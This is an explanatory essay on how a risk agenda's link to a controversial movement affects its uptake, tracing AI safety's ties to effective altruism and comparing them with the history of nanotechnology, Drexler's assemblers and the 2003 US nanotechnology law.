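# How association with a controversial movement affects whether a risk agenda is taken up

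## What does it mean for a risk concern to be identified with a movement?

Warnings about a new technology often come first from a small movement, and many people form a view of the movement before they look at the warning. If they distrust the movement, the warning may receive less research money, legislation and scientific attention than it otherwise would. Other people may also take up the warning under another name. Which of these happens now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the early work on the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI came from people in or close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration began attacking EA by name. The public was worried about AI nonetheless. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy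 to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

A *risk agenda* is a claim that a technology carries a particular danger, together with the research and rules its advocates propose to address it. *Uptake* means that others adopt the agenda, as seen in research funding, laws or official mandates, and the work of mainstream scientists. *Stigma by association* is the credibility a claim loses because of who else holds it, regardless of the evidence for it.

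Discounting a source is sometimes sensible. A listener who cannot check a claim has good reason to ask who is making it, and someone with a record of false alarms deserves less trust. The discount becomes stigma when the reason for it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. For example, a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is not evidence about whether engineers can control a machine. It may be evidence about the judgement of people who trusted the fraudster, so the distinction is not always clear.

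Scientists, funders and legislators together decide whether a risk agenda is taken up, and a bad reputation affects its chances with each group differently. Scientists' hiring, peer review and choice of problems for students determine whether a danger is respectable to study. A field has many such gatekeepers, so an unpopular idea needs support from a good share of them. One willing donor can be enough to fund an agenda, however odd everyone else finds it. Legislators need majorities and have to answer to voters for whom they associate with. An agenda can therefore be well funded but have no political allies, or be popular with voters while university departments ignore it.

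### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) described how scientists distinguish science from other activities when jobs, grants and authority depend on the distinction. In what he called *boundary work*, they publicly describe selected characteristics of science, such as its methods or values, in a way that excludes some rival or neighbour. Gieryn was studying what scientists do in practice, whereas philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that data could, in principle, refute a scientific theory.

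Sometimes the aim is to expel a rival. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty and that the bumps on a person's skull reveal their character. The city's anatomists replied that phrenologists had a religious and political mission that spoiled their objectivity, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they bypassed experts by appealing to popular opinion. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University refused its chair of logic to George Combe, the best-known local phrenologist. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also would not let him form a phrenological section.

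Scientists also use boundary work to expand their authority. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money for science and a place for it in the curriculum, and saw the Church and the engineers as obstacles. He presented science as practical and empirical when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when contrasting it with engineering, which already had practical results.

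A third use is to protect autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because it feared that American research was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded by separating basic research at universities from its technological applications. It argued that the leaks came mostly through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, so the government should leave the universities alone. But elsewhere in the same report, it reminded legislators that basic research feeds technological progress and needs more money.

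Science is both practical and theoretical, so scientists who stress one side are still describing it truthfully, and Gieryn did not accuse them of bad faith. But their interests influence which side they stress. When a chemist or a computer scientist dismisses a warning as science fiction, the wording alone doesn't show whether they are making a sound technical judgement, defending their field's reputation and funding, or doing some of each.

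The end of the phrenology story matters most for risk agendas because it shows that a movement can fail to win recognition while some of its ideas become ordinary science. Physiological psychologists adopted selected ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but never admitted Combe to the scientific community.

### Three explanations for a rejected warning

A risk agenda may fail to win funding, legislation or interest from the relevant scientists because the evidence for the danger is weak, because opponents have money or power at stake, or because the people making the decisions dislike the advocates.

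Public statements are a poor guide to why someone opposes a risk agenda. A company that would lose money under a new rule seldom gives that as its reason for opposing the rule. Its lobbyists are more likely to call the evidence thin or the advocates cranks, and an honest sceptic or a prejudiced one would use the same words. It is more useful to ask what happens when one circumstance changes and the others stay the same.

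| Why the agenda failed | Evidence improves, advocates stay the same | The proposed rule becomes cheap for its opponents | Respected outsiders make the same claim on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Uptake rises | Little change | Little change |
| Money or power at stake | Opponents go on resisting | Uptake rises | Opponents go on resisting |
| Dislike of the advocates | Uptake lags behind the evidence | Little change | Uptake rises |

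The right-hand column is the most useful for identifying stigma. If a claim does better when a different messenger makes it, while the evidence is the same and opponents stand to lose just as much, then the messenger mattered. Experimenters can test this by assigning messengers at random. Historical cases seldom isolate the messenger's effect, because respected outsiders tend to join a cause in response to better evidence, which changes two columns of the table at once.

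The explanations also reinforce one another. If a topic has a bad name, careful researchers avoid it, the evidence stays thin, and a critic ten years later can correctly say so. Interests and dislike combine even more easily, because an industry that opposes a rule on grounds of cost can use other people's dislike of its proponents without sharing it. Loud attacks on a movement are therefore weak evidence that dislike defeated its agenda. Stronger evidence would show that some of the people who decided would have chosen differently if the proposal had come from somebody else.

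Anatomists had several reasons to reject phrenology, and these are hard to separate. The evidence for it was bad. When the philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, he found the opposite, and Combe retreated to calling phrenology an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Phrenology's success would also have threatened the anatomists' reputations and the way the university divided up its subjects. And they had reason to avoid being associated with phrenologists, whose explanation of piety by the size of a brain organ might bring a religious backlash against every scientist in the city. Psychologists later kept some of Gall's ideas, which suggests that the anatomists rejected more than the evidence required, though not that Combe deserved the chair.

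Association can also help an agenda. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) studied American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 and found that a fringe community of futurists told stories about the technology that made government and the public receptive to it. Scientists later used that receptivity to build a respectable field and pushed the futurists to its margins.

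Movements fund work on a problem before governments will, and they bring early attention and people willing to work on it even when it does nothing for a normal career. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference, says he at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks that without such pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. Brandes is sympathetic to the movement, and "nobody" is too strong, since the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good both published warnings about machines beyond human control in the 1960s. But no research field grew out of those warnings at the time, and Brandes has a point that the movement helped build one later.

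Whether a movement has helped or hurt its agenda therefore depends on the comparison. We can compare the agenda's standing today with its standing in a world where the movement never existed, or in one where the movement did its early work and the public then forgot who had done it. A movement could easily have helped by the first comparison and hurt by the second, and people who argue about the reputation of AI safety often have different comparisons in mind.

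### How AI risk became an effective altruist cause

AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, is older than effective altruism. Its modern form took shape in the early 2000s among transhumanists, who hoped technology would greatly extend human lives and abilities but worried that it could go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI development, but he came to worry about the dangers, and over the next few years the institute turned to those instead. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky also wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on how to reason better, whose readers became the core of the rationalist community. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), an outsider who started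 blogging at about the same time, recalls that community growing from a single blog in 2006–07 into a landscape of powerful institutions. Like many observers now, Rao groups all of it, rationalists included, under effective altruism, calling it the "EA formation".

Effective altruism, by contrast, began with charitable giving. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and its members pledged at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. Early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. The movement's interest in AI came through *longtermism*, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that if a trillion people might live in future centuries, then cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves a million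 lives in expectation, which few charities can match. One critic, AlgorithmWatch (2025), a group that campaigns on the present harms of automated systems, defines longtermism more harshly, as the idea that far-future effects "should dominate decision-making relative to present concerns", such as building a hospital.

Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who rejects longtermism still has to address that estimate. This is one reason to judge the concern separately from the reputation of the people who raised it.

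Large sums began to arrive in the mid-2010s, mainly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). By the end of 2023 it had given $100 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in 2023 alone it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government.

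Those last two figures come from VentureBeat, whose account of December 2023 shows how an association forms in the press. One of its reporters had published a story on why AI companies guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. An AI policy expert then told the reporter that anyone not looking for EA influence was "missing the story". The reporter looked and found that a RAND report on the subject had five authors, all with strong EA connections, that the movement's money had helped to pay for the report, and that the security chief of the AI company Anthropic ran an EA book club. Other reporters were tracing the same money to congressional fellows. The story became one about EA's influence, although the argument for guarding the weights still rested on what a thief could do with them. Sella Nevo, one of the report's authors, explained that until recently EA had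 been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had spent long in the field had probably come across it.

People often apply the label "effective altruist" to others who do not apply it to themselves. Anthropic is an example. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and its early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Yet neither she nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account by a former sympathiser, calls Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres's description may affect Anthropic's reputation more than how the Amodeis describe themselves, because observers decide whether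 to discount the company's concerns about risk.

#### The collapse of FTX

The association with effective altruism did AI safety little harm until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken moral advice from MacAskill since a lunch in 2012 and had become the public face of effective altruism. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

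FTX clearly damaged the effective altruism movement internally. In a later survey of members by the research group Rethink Priorities, 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 41% agreed that it had a vacuum of leadership. The evidence from outside the movement is thinner. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of 4,890 American adults in 2024, asked people who had heard of effective altruism to explain what it was. Nine alluded to FTX, and all nine viewed the movement negatively, making up more than half of the respondents with a negative view. When Rethink Priorities repeated the survey with about 5,600 adults in early 2025, people who understood what effective altruism was and knew of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not heard of FTX. These groups are small, and people who follow financial scandals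 may differ from others in many ways, but in both surveys people who mentioned or knew of FTX tended to view the movement less favorably.

Only 1–2% of American adults could give even a loose account of effective altruism, so few people had an opinion of it that FTX could damage. Any effect FTX had on the standing of AI safety must have come mostly through the small number of people who read about such subjects for their work, including journalists, congressional staff, academics and donors.

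The FTX fraud is a nearly ideal test of stigma because it damaged the reputation of AI safety's backers without changing the evidence about AI. But FTX had also been funding AI safety work, and that funding stopped. A project that shrank in 2023 may therefore have done so because of stigma or just because it lost its grant.

#### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a lack of candour but giving no details. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to resign, and Altman returned within days. Fortune (2023) reported a leading theory at the time that the board feared Altman was moving too fast. According to VentureBeat, every board member from outside the company had some connection to effective altruism. Because of these connections, headlines worldwide presented the episode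 as the work of effective altruists.

Later evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of a dispute over safety. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and the decision to dismiss him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. OpenAI had just reinstated Altman and might well have preferred that version, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, also gave the loss of trust as the main reason. In her account, in Fortune (2024), Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

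The law firm's report corrected the headlines four months later, but by then they had already affected the movement's reputation. Outsiders could, however, fairly infer more from this episode than from FTX. Many people in AI safety favoured OpenAI's structure, in which a non-profit board could overrule commercial interests, as a remedy. When the board used that power and lost within a week, this was evidence about how well the remedy worked, so some of the loss of confidence in the agenda was a response to that evidence rather than stigma.

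### Who effective altruists are, and who else worries about AI

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, because anyone can join by saying they are one. The movement's own 2024 survey drew 2,078 responses and probably over-represents the most committed members. Forlini reports that 70% of respondents leaned left, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. Only 4.5% leaned right, so a Republican politician who attacks the movement offends almost nobody in their own party. Members' youth and elite schooling also make the movement easy for critics of any political leaning to caricature.

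The same survey shows that effective altruism and AI safety are far from the same thing. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. When asked how to divide the movement's resources, they allocated 35% on average to longtermist causes, slightly less than to helping people alive now. Respondents who deferred more to mainstream experts put less weight on AI risk. Olvera (2026), a member of the movement, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that a movement which paid for bednets is now famous for predicting that AI will kill everyone, although many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe it will.

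The gap is even wider in the other direction, among people who worry about AI but don't belong to effective altruism. Some of those most alarmed about AI reject the movement. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that it has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and that humanists should lead instead. Most worried people have never heard of the movement. In the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, Republicans and Democrats rated the importance of AI risk about equally, though Democrats liked a short description of effective altruism better (73% positive, against 59% of Republicans). Only 1–2% of adults knew what the movement was in early 2025, while 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity in September 2026. On those figures, even if everyone who knew what the movement was had been worried about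 AI, they would have made up about one in thirty of the worried, though awareness has surely risen since officials began denouncing effective altruism on television.

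## What happened to nanotechnology's original risk agenda?

The futurists who made nanotechnology popular also warned about its dangers, and the scientists who later pushed them aside also rejected their warnings. In 1986 few people outside the engineer Eric Drexler's circle used the word "nanotechnology". By 2004 the US government was spending nearly a billion dollars a year on research under that name, and hardly any of it concerned the machines Drexler had proposed or the catastrophe they might cause.

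### Drexler's machines

Drexler studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, and many of his friends there belonged to the L5 Society, which promoted space colonies. He was also reading about molecular biology. Living cells contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. Drexler reasoned that engineers would eventually design their own molecular machines, including ones that could build other machines.

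In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described assemblers, devices that would put molecules in exact positions under the control of a program. Large numbers of them could build almost any object from cheap raw materials. He called the technology *molecular manufacturing*, or molecular nanotechnology, and expected it to bring material abundance, repair ageing cells and make space accessible.

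Self-replication was the source of both the benefits and the danger. Drexler imagined an assembler that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. If they did not run out of materials, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The scenario in which such machines escape and consume the biosphere was called *grey goo*. Drexler thought careful preparation could prevent it, and wanted people to start preparing decades before anyone could build an assembler.

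Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to inform people about both the promise and the dangers of nanotechnology. Its followers were mostly engineers, and the institute also took an interest in artificial intelligence, life extension and space. People who came to it to think about self-replicating machines therefore also met people who hoped to live for centuries. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history of how advocates persuaded Washington to support nanotechnology, quotes a critic who said, "You might as well call it nanoreligion."

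Drexler was nonetheless hard to dismiss as a crank. He earned a doctorate from MIT in 1991 and published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, the next year. In June 1992 he testified before Senator Al Gore's subcommittee about molecular manufacturing as a clean replacement for polluting industry, and Gore was enthusiastic. The movement then had better access to politicians than to chemists, most of whom had never heard of its ideas or thought them science fiction.

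### Scientists keep the word and change its meaning

To reconstruct what happened next, Granqvist and Laurila interviewed 16 people in the spring of 2006, including officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists. They also read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 news and opinion items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 stories from major American newspapers and business publications. In each source, they looked at who was describing nanotechnology, what those people meant by it and whom they were trying to exclude. The interviewees already knew the outcome, and futurists edited the newsletter, so these two sources may be biased in favor of the people who produced them. The hearing transcripts are a better guide to who had influence and when, because they show whom Congress invited.

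A rival definition appeared almost at once, in October 1987, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology, by which it meant making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a small molecule. The American government later settled on roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A definition by size covers a great deal of ordinary chemistry, physics and electronics, and doesn't require anyone to believe in assemblers. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option".

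Scientists had financial reasons to adopt the word "nanotechnology". In the late 1990s Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for physics and chemistry stagnated, and a science lobbyist recalled in an interview that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences again. McCray also cites the end of the Cold War, which had removed the military argument for basic research, and the fear of losing markets to Japan, whose trade ministry had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), spent several years building support among federal agencies for a joint programme. In March 1999 he presented the White House with the plan, which would cost about $500 million a year.

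Roco's early reports were sober, but others promoted the field less soberly. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, told a House committee in June 1999 that "a golden new era" was about to begin. Smalley had given keynote talks at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997 and later acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had first drawn him to the field. A year before Smalley's testimony, Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, had told Congress about manufactured objects that would repair themselves, a promise McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. A physicist whom Granqvist and Laurila interviewed thought that researchers seeking funding had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler".

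Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $115 million in 1997 to $270 million in 2000 and $961 million in 2004, according to *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), a draft paper on how the government handled the technology's social effects. The association with futurists had not hurt the scientists so far, and had probably helped them. Drexler complained that the scientists had relabelled their existing work to get the money.

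### How the danger became a liability

In April 2000, less than three months after Clinton's announcement, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy took Drexler's self-replicating machines seriously but, unlike Drexler, concluded that the danger was impossible to manage and that scientists should give up some lines of research. Joy had helped design the internet's infrastructure, which made him hard to dismiss as a Luddite, and major newspapers covered the essay widely.

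The NNI's supporters were then waiting for Congress to approve its first budget. They had just watched European consumers turn against genetically modified food, and at a Senate hearing that May the chairman brought up the "hysteria and fear" over such food. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay affected the debate in Congress that summer, and Congress approved the money with support from both parties. Scientists were worried about what the public might do later.

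Nanotechnology researchers at first ignored Joy, but by November 2000, when *Science* ran an article called "Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?", they were fighting back. Some of those quoted in the article called Joy's fears implausible or wrong. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford University, told the magazine, "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." His remark is a clear example of boundary work because it is about whom scientists should be seen with. "Divorce" was an apt word, since Nobel laureates had been speaking at Foresight's conferences only a few years before.

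The fears kept spreading anyway. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people, came out in November 2002 with a first printing of about 1.6 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, published a critical report that drew on the futurists' warnings, and later demanded a moratorium on research. That spring newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the phrase. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999 and more than 1,750 in 2003.

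Companies were nervous too. Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* described new businesses that wanted investors to think about stronger plastics and better display screens, and feared that talk of nanobots would scare those investors off or bring on the moratorium. By then Smalley belonged to both camps, because he had co-founded a carbon nanotube company in 2000.

Bennett and Sarewitz suggest an unflattering reason why scientists fought so hard. If runaway replication is possible, giving up some research would be sensible. Scientists find that unthinkable, so they have to deem replication impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit this is speculation, and a chemist who had honestly concluded that assemblers could not work would have argued just as hard. The chemistry is therefore worth examining.

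### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley set out his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, starting from arithmetic that Drexler had no reason to dispute. An ounce of silicon contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so an assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years, to build an ounce of similar material. Assemblers are therefore useful only in enormous numbers, and the obvious way to produce that many is for them to copy themselves. If assemblers are impossible, there is no reason to worry about grey goo.

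He then gave two reasons for thinking they were impossible:

- **Fat fingers.** When an atom forms a new bond, the atoms around it shift as well. Smalley reckoned that between five and fifteen atoms take part in a typical reaction, all within a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction fully, a robot would need a finger for each of them. The fingers would themselves consist of atoms, and so many could not fit into so small a space.
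- **Sticky fingers.** A finger has to bond to an atom to pick it up, and the atom may then refuse to let go. Researchers at IBM had already spelled out the company's name with 35 atoms, but those were atoms of xenon, which hardly bonds to anything, on a surface cooled almost to absolute zero. Carbon, Drexler's preferred building material, bonds strongly.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping every atom. They hold molecules next to each other in the right position, and ordinary forces between the atoms complete the reaction. In Drexler's design, a mechanical arm would carry a reactive molecule on its tip and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. He called this *mechanosynthesis*.

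Smalley did not answer until 1 December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between him and Drexler. He now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water can make little beyond the materials of living things, which rules out steel and silicon chips.

Drexler answered that he had mentioned enzymes only to show that positioning molecules works. His factories would use no water or enzymes, because conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the molecules together. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together in the right place does not make them react as intended. Something has to guide all the atoms throughout the reaction, as an enzyme does, and he did not believe that a simple arm could. He said Drexler was living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want", and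 ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

Drexler's allies continued the argument in Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, which is partisan but gives two specific replies. The first is that many enzymes work without water. Chemists had shown in 1984 that some function in organic solvents, and a few act on vapours with no liquid present. The second is a calculation by Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle, published in 1998, of how a tool could add one carbon atom to a diamond surface. The tool's tip ends in a reactive carbon atom, which bonds to the surface without an energy barrier. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of the atom's two bonds to the tip, and pulls away to break the other. The twist answers the sticky-fingers problem, at least on paper, because it weakens the tool's hold on the atom before the tool pulls away.

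Drexler won the first part of this argument. Smalley had claimed to show that no machine could control chemistry by position, but every living cell has machines that do so, and Smalley conceded the point. His claim about water was also too strong. But neither point shows that anyone could build an assembler. Enzymes that work in a solvent don't make diamond, and Walch and Merkle had calculated only one step in a process that would need a vast number of reliable ones. Foresight described the rest as engineering that required no scientific breakthroughs, with much more confidence than a calculation of one reaction could justify.

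The exchange also includes a comment by the magazine's deputy editor, Rudy Baum, that Smalley's objections went "beyond the scientific" because Smalley believed talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. That belief may explain why he presented a serious difficulty as an impossibility, though it doesn't make his objections wrong.

### The study that Congress changed

In early 2003, when Congress was writing a law to make the NNI permanent, it was still listening to the futurists. On 9 April the House Science Committee heard four witnesses. Two were futurists, Peterson, for Foresight, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected machines to become more intelligent than people. The other two were Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice who studied the safety of nanomaterials, and Langdon Winner, a political scientist. In its briefing paper, printed in *The Societal Implications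 of Nanotechnology* (2003), the committee credited Joy's essay and Crichton's novel with stirring up the debate, but noted that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction. Granqvist and Laurila found that the futurists' long-term dangers dominated the session, and that the nearer risks Colvin raised received less attention.

Acting on what they had heard, committee members David Wu and Brad Sherman proposed two studies on 1 May, Wu's on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and Sherman's on rules for safe nanotechnology, according to the House Science Committee's report on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The committee accepted both by voice vote. It rejected a proposal by Sherman and Chris Bell to reserve 5% of the bill's funding, about $118 million over three years, for research on social and ethical questions. Six days later the House passed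 the bill by 405 votes to 19, after almost three hours of debate that centred on the technology's effects on society, according to AIP's FYI in *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

The law that President Bush signed on 3 December, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), differed from the bill that left the U.S. House committee in May, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The table compares the two.

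| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing": technical barriers, whether it is feasible and, if so, a timescale and research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly": whether it is feasible |
| Safety study | Within six years; covers self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the spread of molecular manufacturing | In the first three-yearly review; covers self-replicating machines and their release into nature, but not molecular manufacturing |
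| Machine intelligence | Research on "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | Research on "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
| Public consultation | No citizens' panels, which the committee had voted down | Citizens' panels among the suggested methods |

With the small change in the first row, Congress replaced an open question about Drexler's proposal with one that already had an answer. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a film. Chemists had been getting molecules to do this for years. The National Research Council, which had to carry out the study, interpreted its task more broadly in its 2006 report.

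The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, publicly wrote that people who believed in such a plot lived in "their mom's basements". The bill texts show that the wording changed, but not who changed it. The best evidence that lobbying was responsible is the reported admission, which the magazine heard second-hand.

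The change left some futurist ideas in the law. Oddly, Congress still asked for advice on controlling self-replicating machines, and wanted it sooner than the House had, after dropping the study of whether anyone could build the technology behind them. The wording on artificial intelligence also became more dramatic. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute that passage to the concerns of a single representative. They explain that Congress usually passes science bills by unanimous consent, so any member can hold one up, and the sponsors give way on points that matter little to them. A paragraph about superhuman machines was easy to concede, but an official finding that molecular manufacturing was feasible, complete with a research agenda, could have redirected money and revived the public's fears.

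That same December the NNI held a large workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Granqvist and Laurila found no futurists among the participants, although futurists had made up half the witnesses at the House hearing on the same subject eight months earlier. The workshop's report covered education, the risks of nanomaterials and unequal access to the technology, and largely dismissed the futurists' concerns.

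### Nanoparticles take the place of grey goo

Scientists pointed the public to a different hazard, the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen. Tiny particles can get into parts of the body that larger ones cannot reach. A gram of particles 20 nanometres across also has a hundred times the surface area of a gram of the same material in particles 2,000 nanometres across, which gives it far more surface on which to react with living tissue. A substance that is safe as a coarse powder may therefore be dangerous as a fine one.

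The field was much more comfortable with the risk that nanomaterials might be toxic. Toxicologists could test for it with animals and cell cultures and publish the results in ordinary journals. If one material proved harmful, companies could stop using it while other work continued. Researchers had no way to test for grey goo, and if Joy was right, the only remedy was to abandon the research.

But campaigners and companies that disagreed about almost everything else agreed that nanoparticles should be tested for toxicity, so the issue was not just a diversion that scientists had invented. The ETC Group had raised health and environmental risks as early as 1999, along with the question of who would profit from the technology. In its July 2003 report, Greenpeace put aside the apocalyptic scenarios and called for more environmental research. The same month, the NanoBusiness Alliance set up a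 task force on safety.

Funding for safety research was modest at first. The U.S. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology at five agencies over the four years from 2005, of which about $25 million, less than 1%, was for the Environmental Protection Agency. Other agencies studied safety too. By the National Nanotechnology Initiative's own count, spending on environmental, health and safety research was about $35 million in 2005 and had roughly doubled by 2008.

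Social and ethical research received less money. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the NSF spent about $10 million on it in the NNI's first four years, when the whole initiative spent about $2.7 billion. That is under 0.4%, whereas the law required the Human Genome Project to spend 5% of its budget on such questions. In the initiative's first year, the NSF invited proposals on societal implications but received few and funded none. Things improved after the 2003 Act, and in August 2004 the NSF opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, worth about $2.6 million a year for five years. Bennett and Sarewitz thought the Act's requirement to bring social researchers into nanotechnology centres was new and potentially important. They also observed that scholars of science and society had ignored nanotechnology until there were grants to study it, leaving the subject to Drexler,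 Joy, activists and novelists.

Joy's essay and Crichton's novel did influence policy. Bennett and Sarewitz see the Act's social provisions as Congress's response to the public argument that began around the time of Joy's essay. On their reading, the futurists' warning helped to create a research programme, though mostly on other risks. Drexler's own subject, molecular manufacturing, gained nothing from it. The Foresight Nanotech Institute put the government's direct spending on molecular manufacturing at zero, and by January 2004 Peterson was telling Foresight's members to expect more emphasis on the technology's benefits.

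## Was the association the cause, or were the science and the money?

Doubts about whether Drexler's machines could be built also weakened his warning, because few people will prepare for the escape of something they think impossible. Scientists may have turned away because the case for assemblers was weak, because a fast-growing budget was at stake, or because they did not want to be associated with Drexler's followers.

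### How good was the case for assemblers?

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, held a workshop in February 2005 on the question Congress had left it. Its committee found that self-assembly was feasible, since manufacturers already used it to make materials and simple devices. The committee then considered the harder question of whether a factory could build complex objects with molecular precision.

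Self-assembly alone will not make a complex product, because it has no way to correct errors. Each extra part adds another chance of a fatal mistake, until almost none of the finished objects work. Some process has to steer the assembly. Drexler had proposed one, which the committee called "site-specific chemistry". The committee pictured his machines either as tiny versions of the scanning probe microscopes that push atoms around on surfaces, or as something like a ribosome that builds in three dimensions.

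The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) did not rule out the machines Drexler proposed. It acknowledged that his arguments used accepted science and that researchers had already used microscopes to carry out a few reactions at chosen sites. But to make large objects, the machines would have to be very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy, and many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. The committee concluded that the eventual speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket. The comparison was generous, since rockets did later reach space, but the same sentence also mentioned space elevators, which nobody has built.

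The committee asked researchers to identify the basic experimental steps that mattered most for the long-term goal, and to outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be useful in themselves. It recommended funding people who could produce demonstrations and connect them to the theory, but did not name a sum or propose a programme.

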